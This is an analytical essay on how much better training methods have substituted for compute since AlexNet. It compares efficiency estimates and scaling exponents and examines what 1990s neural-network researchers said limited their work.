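The compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. Most of EfficientNet's reduction came from training for fewer epochs, and most of ShuffleNet's came from doing less arithmetic per image. The newer VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

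The factor of 44 is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and stopping there would have made the factor 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the step size shrank during training for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured savings by a factor of two to four. They argue that 44 is still more likely to be too low than too high, because nobody had tuned the later networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly.

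Their largest estimated saving elsewhere is less certain. They estimate that the Transformer needed 61 times less compute than the translation network Seq2Seq to reach the same quality, assuming that Seq2Seq took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Published estimates for Seq2Seq differ nearly eightfold, so the true factor could be anywhere from 11 to 85.

The ImageNet result shows that better methods can substitute for compute. With EfficientNet's methods, matching AlexNet takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. ASCI Red, at the cautious guess of 10¹¹ FLOP/s, could have done this in 1997 in about 30 hours instead of 54 days. In 1989, IBM's GF11 could in principle have done the arithmetic in a little over a month, though it could not have stored the photographs.

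Methods from 2019 needed a forty-fourth of AlexNet's compute to match its performance. Methods from 1998 presumably would have needed more compute than AlexNet, since they lacked time-savers such as its simpler activation function. Hernandez and Brown believe that AlexNet greatly reduced the compute needed for its level of performance, but they did not try to measure the reduction because that would require scaling up the earlier systems. They suggest that the first system to reach a new level of performance may represent a 100-fold gain in efficiency or more, which the factor of 44 does not include.

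### Better methods as a multiplier on compute

One view is that a better method acts like extra compute. If a new method is m times as efficient, then

effective compute = m × C,

and the scaling law applies to effective compute. On a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, the whole line shifts sideways and keeps its slope. An old method that is m times less efficient can then always match the new one, given m times the compute. With this reasoning, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and got 7.5 million.

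Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a version of this model to published ImageNet results. Starting from a set of 124 networks, they related accuracy to compute, number of training images and year. They estimated that better methods had the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. They attributed 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a 2015 network, to methods and 35% to compute. From AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a much larger image Transformer, they attributed about 44% each to methods and compute, and the rest to extra data.

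Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for text, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which compounds to a 22,000-fold gain over nine years. They also tried models in which the exponent changed over time. These predicted held-out results about as well as the model with a fixed exponent, so they could not tell from the data whether the exponent had changed.

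The multiplier is practical because it needs only one number, and several measured improvements do change the compute needed by a roughly constant factor. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the choice between plain gradient descent and Adam had this effect. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, also uses effective compute. It acknowledges that the measure hides any difference between small and large scales but treats it as useful enough, partly because major AI laboratories plan with it.

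Nobody has observed the largest multipliers directly, which weakens the estimates. Ho and colleagues point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000 times, and that some new methods may bring little or no benefit in small models.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

If a new method changes the slope of the line, its advantage depends on how much compute a developer has. The most direct test is the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers by Gundlach and colleagues. Once a fixed 1.9 for unpredictable text was subtracted from the loss, both followed a power law, with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

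To match an LSTM that uses compute C, a Transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The LSTM's disadvantage therefore grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in its compute. An LSTM improves as much from 100,000 times more compute as a Transformer does from 4,000 times more. Halving the excess loss takes about 1,700 times the compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times with an LSTM.

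In this picture, extra compute can still substitute for the better method, but the amount required keeps rising. With enough compute, always a finite amount, the LSTM could match any loss the Transformer reaches.

Gundlach and colleagues used these exponents to explain the large gains that Ho and colleagues had found. They extended their lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The switch to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between network size and data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. For a developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimated a gain of about 20 times, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law gives over ten years.

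The total depends heavily on the extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticised an earlier version of the study for extending its results by five orders of magnitude, since the effect of scale might itself change with scale. Earlier research is divided on whether exponents differ between designs. Gundlach and colleagues cite studies from 2017 and 2022 that found little difference, and a 2021 study of speech in which Transformers improved faster than LSTMs.

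Forethought, a research organisation, argues in its 2026 *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that the study by Gundlach and colleagues understates the effect of scale. The study assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each input. Forethought cites one study that puts the gain at 7 times at 10²² FLOP and another that puts it at 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the gain grows with compute.

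Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined training recipes for each year from 2019 to 2025 with collections of text from the same years. They trained models with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute, and switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as 12 times the compute. Some of the gains that earlier estimates attributed to better algorithms may therefore have come from better data. Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale, and that careful selection of text may matter less for large models.

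*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the influence may also run the other way, with growing compute leading researchers to produce methods suited to large scale. By the same logic, researchers in the 1990s would have kept whatever worked best on a workstation. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method with a steeper slope can look unremarkable, or even worse than the alternatives, in a small test.

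### Old methods that stop improving

If an older method's performance levels off below that of a better one, no amount of compute will close the gap. In their definitions, Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute it would need as undefined, or informally infinite.

The formula that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted has such a ceiling built in. It multiplies a term for compute by a term for data, and neither can exceed 1:

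accuracy = σ(compute term) × σ(data term), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

With the best estimates for 2012, the compute term is 0.71 and the data term is 0.86, so the formula predicts 61% accuracy on the first guess for AlexNet. With the same images, it predicts 80% for 100,000 times more compute and 86% for unlimited compute, with an uncertainty range of 77% to 91% for that ceiling. The power law with an exponent of 0.11 predicts 89% after the same 100,000-fold increase. Both formulas describe published ImageNet results reasonably well, but they differ on whether a network with AlexNet's methods and data could ever reach 89%.

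A ceiling on accuracy also makes any single efficiency figure depend on the target accuracy. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halves in less than a month, because early networks might need "arbitrary amounts of compute" to match the best recent ones. Hernandez and Brown found that the halving time varied less with the target, at 16 months for AlexNet's accuracy and 17 months for ResNet-50's higher accuracy. But they measured only accuracy levels that existing networks had reached, where the compute used by the old method was known.

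Training can also break down before the network reaches any ceiling. Patel and Han think better training recipes mattered mainly because they made large amounts of compute usable. As networks and runs grow, the error signals can explode or vanish, and memory runs out. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer using plain gradient descent with more than 128 examples per update. Sun and Iyyer's 16-layer language model also failed without residual connections.

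### From modern networks to those of the 1990s

Nearly all these laws come from networks trained after 2010. Thompson and colleagues' fit runs from AlexNet onwards, and Ho and colleagues' data start in 2012. The LSTM in the 2025 experiments had an old design, but Gundlach and colleagues trained it with AdamW, a modern step-size schedule and carefully chosen starting weights. A network trained with 1997 methods might have had a lower exponent, or might not have followed a power law at all.

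The efficiency trends give very uncertain estimates when extrapolated back to LeNet-5, which appeared almost 14 years before AlexNet. If efficiency had doubled every 16 months over that period, the methods of 1998 would have needed about 1,300 times AlexNet's compute to match it, or 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If it had doubled every nine months, they would have needed about 350,000 times AlexNet's compute, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what GPT-3 took in 2020. Nobody has measured the rate for those years, and both figures assume that the old methods could have matched AlexNet given enough compute.

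The Berkeley speech networks are the main exception, because their exponent of 0.07 comes from networks of the 1990s. But it covers only a 16-fold range of arithmetic per pass, and returns were already diminishing at the upper end. If the exponent had held for five orders of magnitude, a word error rate of 33% would have fallen to about 15%, still higher than the rates of the best conventional systems of 1998.

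## What the researchers said held them back

Estimates of training compute show what researchers ran, but not why they kept their networks small. The main evidence for their reasons is what they said in papers at the time and in later lectures and interviews. Researchers can report which ideas they tried, which they dropped and what they were waiting for, but they are less reliable about what a faster machine would have achieved, since they never had one to try.

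### Statements from 1987 to 2012

Sejnowski and Rosenberg blamed limited computing resources for NETtalk's small size, but they first gave another reason for its seven-letter window. Earlier research had found that nearby letters supply much of the information needed to pronounce a letter. They knew that the short window lost some information about stress, which can depend on letters further away. A faster computer would have allowed a wider window, which they had found to be more accurate, but they wrote that their main goal was to study how a network spreads information among its units, "rather than achieve perfect performance".

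LeCun's group gave the clearest statement from the time that slow machines ruled out an experiment, writing that in 1989 they did not even consider a network as complex as LeNet-5. Their workstations were too slow for one, though Warp was not, and in the same passage the group also cited a lack of data. The Berkeley speech group forecast that size would help and acted on this with its 21-day run.

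Other researchers argued about theory. In 1995 Larry Jackel, who ran LeCun's research group at Bell Labs, made a bet with Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines. Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three developers, describes the bet in a lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. Jackel bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets, taking it for granted that they did. Vapnik bet that there would not, and that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Neither man bet on hardware, though Hinton, looking back, considers hardware and data the real limits.

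Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006*, an essay on the history of AI and its next 25 years, emphasised "ongoing dramatic hardware speedups" five years before AlexNet. But the essay was about AI in general, with a particular interest in programs that improve themselves, so it is weak evidence that anyone expected faster machines to overcome the limits of 1990s neural networks.

In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that all their experiments suggested they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Both did help, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better methods contributed more than compute over the next three years.

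The AlexNet paper also qualifies its claim that GPU memory and training time were the main limits on the network's size. During training, Krizhevsky and colleagues cut random patches from each photograph and mirrored them, which multiplied the number of possible training images by 2,048. They wrote that without this, the network would have memorised so much of its training data that they would have had to use a much smaller one. The CPU prepared the patches while the GPUs trained on the previous batch, so this added no training time. Researchers who didn't know this method might have gained little from faster GPUs.

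### Hinton's numbers

Hinton says in the same lecture that most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. He gives three reasons. Computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and researchers started deep networks with weights that were too small, so the error signals died out on their way back through the layers (the vanishing gradient problem). The popular explanation was instead that backpropagation could not make use of several layers. The lecture is part of an online course that Hinton's University of Toronto page lists under 2012, the year of AlexNet.

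People more often quote a stronger version. Course slides from the University of Waterloo credit Hinton with four lessons: computers were "millions of times too slow", labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, researchers chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong activation function. Negruseri (2016), in *Why didn't neural networks work back in 1986*, links to a recorded talk by Hinton as the source of two slides on the subject. The list does not specify which machines he had in mind, so its figure of millions is weaker evidence than the figure in the lecture.

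A founder of Thinking Machines, the company that built the Connection Machine, gives a similar figure in an oral history for Web of Stories. He says that people did use the computer for neural networks but that it was "thousands of times too slow to really make it work".

The table compares these statements with AlexNet's hardware and data. AlexNet is only one possible standard, because neither man said exactly what the old machines were too slow for.

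| Statement | Comparison with AlexNet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Computers thousands of times too slow (Hinton's lecture) | Peak speed of the two GPUs and of LeNet-5's processor | 7,900 |
| The same | Speed achieved in training by each | 85,000 |
| Computers millions of times too slow (reposted list) | Speed achieved by the GPUs and by NETtalk's VAX | 8 million |
| Connection Machine thousands of times too slow | Speed achieved by the GPUs and estimated for the CM-2 | 4,000 |
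| Labelled data hundreds of times too small (Hinton's lecture) | ImageNet photographs and zip-code digits | 165 |
| The same | ImageNet photographs and MNIST digits | 20 |
| Labelled data thousands of times too small (reposted list) | ImageNet photographs and NETtalk's 1,000 common words | 1,200 |

Both of Hinton's figures for speed are reasonable if they refer to different dates. At least by peak speed, "millions" fits the machines of the mid-1980s and "thousands" fits those of the late 1990s. The gap in training compute also shrinks, from 17 million times between NETtalk and AlexNet to nearer 200,000 times between LeNet-5 and AlexNet. But part of the second gap comes from AlexNet's larger training set, so it reflects a shortage of data as well as slow computers.

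The figures also describe the computers that researchers normally used, and some supercomputers were much faster. GF11 was only about 260 times slower than the GPUs that trained AlexNet, and ASCI Red roughly matched them. The CM-2 was fast enough to train LeNet-5 but would have taken about 60 years to train AlexNet.

Two of the four lessons in the reposted list concern mistakes in method that a faster computer alone would not have corrected. The simpler activation function mattered a great deal for AlexNet but hardly at all for the zip-code network that Karpathy rebuilt. So these lessons matter most for networks larger and deeper than most people were training in the 1990s.

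Hinton did not always mention slow computers when he explained why deep networks fell out of favour. In the abstract for a Microsoft talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, he wrote that labelled data were scarce and the weights were hard to optimise. His remedy was pre-training on unlabelled data, which speech researchers later found unnecessary. The 2017 prologue to the AlexNet paper, which Hinton co-wrote, says many researchers were wrong to think that training a deep network from random weights was too difficult.

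In his slides for *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, Hinton says neural networks lost ground in the 1990s because other methods worked better on "modest-sized datasets". This matches the digit results only loosely, since LeNet-5 trained on distorted digits did as well as the best support vector machine. He credits the later success of neural networks to data, compute and "a few technical tricks". Hinton lists similar causes in his different accounts, but he gives computer speed varying weight and never says how he arrived at his numbers.

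### LeCun on software, data and interest

LeCun dates the loss of interest in neural networks to about 1995. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* episode, he said he had been too close to events to judge the cause without bias. He offered some guesses, but slow computers were not among the main ones.

His first guess was that beginners could not get the networks to work. They had to write backpropagation themselves in Fortran or C. They chose poor starting weights, and they made their networks too small because textbooks warned against having too many parameters. Many had no data except XOR, a toy problem with four possible inputs. They often updated the weights only once per pass through the data, which slows learning. When the network failed half the time, they gave up.

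Papers of the period support parts of this account. LeCun's own group followed a rule that tied a network's size to the number of training examples, and was puzzled when oversized networks did well. The fast GF11 program updated its weights only once per epoch, a bad habit that the hardware encouraged, so hardware and bad habits are not entirely separate explanations.

Good software existed, but few people could use it. LeCun and his collaborators wrote their own Lisp interpreter and later a compiler for it, and he says nobody would invest that much effort without believing completely in the idea. AT&T's lawyers would not have let them release the code. AT&T also held two patents on convolutional networks. When the company split up in 1996, the patents went to its former subsidiary NCR, where LeCun says nobody knew what a convolutional network was. He stopped working on machine learning until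 about 2002, then worked on convolutional networks again until 2007, hoping that NCR would not notice.

*The Hardware Lottery* (2020), an essay about how hardware shapes research, also lists the lack of shared software as an obstacle, but it mainly blames hardware. It says that ordinary processors ran out of memory bandwidth so quickly that training networks with multiple layers "simply wasn't possible". This is too strong, because LeCun's group trained several such networks on ordinary workstations, but slow memory probably helps to explain why the processor used for LeNet-5 reached only 3% of its peak speed.

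LeCun recalls having plenty of computing power and data when he joined Bell Labs in October 1988. He told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Machine Learning* podcast, that he arrived with his code for convolutional networks already written. His colleagues gave him a big computer and about 7,000 zip-code digits, which was considered a huge dataset at the time. Within two months he had beaten every earlier result on those digits.

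If the computer was the SUN-4/260 on which the zip-code network trained for three days, two months was enough time for about twenty such runs, one after another. Warp was several hundred times faster, but the workstation was enough to beat the competition, so at first LeCun had little reason to want a faster one. His earlier experiments in Toronto had used characters that he drew with a computer mouse, and at Bell Labs he first gained data as much as speed.

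In a joint interview with Hinton for Communications of the ACM, LeCun says he was surprised by how late the revolution came, because "we had evidence that they were working before". On this view, researchers neglected a method that already worked. In another article in the same magazine, though, he says that layer-by-layer training on unlabelled data works very well with "very fast machines and very large datasets", which had only recently become available. The statements are compatible, because convolutional networks worked on digits in the 1990s but needed much more computing power and data to work on photographs.

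### Schmidhuber on hardware

Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss institute IDSIA trained some of the large GPU networks of 2011. In a section of his *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) headed "It's the Hardware, Stupid!", he argues that the recent successes of deep learning come from algorithms of the last millennium and would have been impossible without faster computers. He estimates that computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941, when Konrad Zuse's Z3 performed about one operation per second.

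A tenfold fall in the price of computing every five years is the same as a halving every 18 months. At that rate, computing became about 600 times cheaper between LeNet-5 and AlexNet, while training compute grew 170,000-fold. Between NETtalk and AlexNet, computing became about 115,000 times cheaper, while training compute grew 17-million-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, cheaper computing therefore accounts for roughly half of the first increase and 70% of the second. The rest came from changes that the trend leaves out, such as the move to graphics chips and longer training runs.

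The claim that the algorithms were old is harder to judge. Dropout, which helped Karpathy's version of the zip-code network, is a good test. Schmidhuber describes it as a variation of the stochastic delta rule, which S. J. Hanson published in 1990, a year after the original network. If so, a similar technique was available almost from the start, and machines were fast enough to use it, but researchers did not know it was worth trying on this problem.

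Schmidhuber has a stake in this argument. If the algorithms from around 1990 were sufficient and only the hardware was missing, much of the credit for modern AI belongs to people publishing then. He traces many current methods to his own group's work in 1990 and 1991. He also complains that a survey by LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton leaves out the pioneers.

### Hindsight and missing witnesses

The AlexNet developers also had a stake in their explanation. In a prologue written after their success, they attributed the earlier disappointments to a lack of labelled data and computation, the two things that AlexNet had. They also recalled that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Compute figures can't show that kind of obstacle. Reviewers who thought this way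 would have been unlikely to support a large training run, however fast the computers were.

The researchers' memories of numbers are also unreliable. LeCun recalls about 5,000 training digits at Bell Labs, while the 1989 network used 7,291. This error does not matter, but Hinton's round factors are also memories or rough judgements, and people have quoted them so often that they look like measurements.

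Researchers' recollections are most useful for ideas they dropped before publishing anything. Hinton says that he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams invented backpropagation in 1981 but abandoned it because it did not work very well on the first problem they tried. In 1985 he tried it again and found that it worked pretty well. He does not say what had changed. At Schmidhuber's rate, computing had become about six times cheaper in those four years, which may have helped, but the three had given up after only one discouraging test.

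Nearly all the researchers quoted here kept believing in neural networks, or returned to them, and turned out to be right. Those who left for support vector machines might give other reasons, such as better theory and repeatable results, which Hinton lists among the advantages of those methods. Even the account of Vapnik's position in the 1995 bet comes from Hinton, who told the story to show that both bettors had been wrong.
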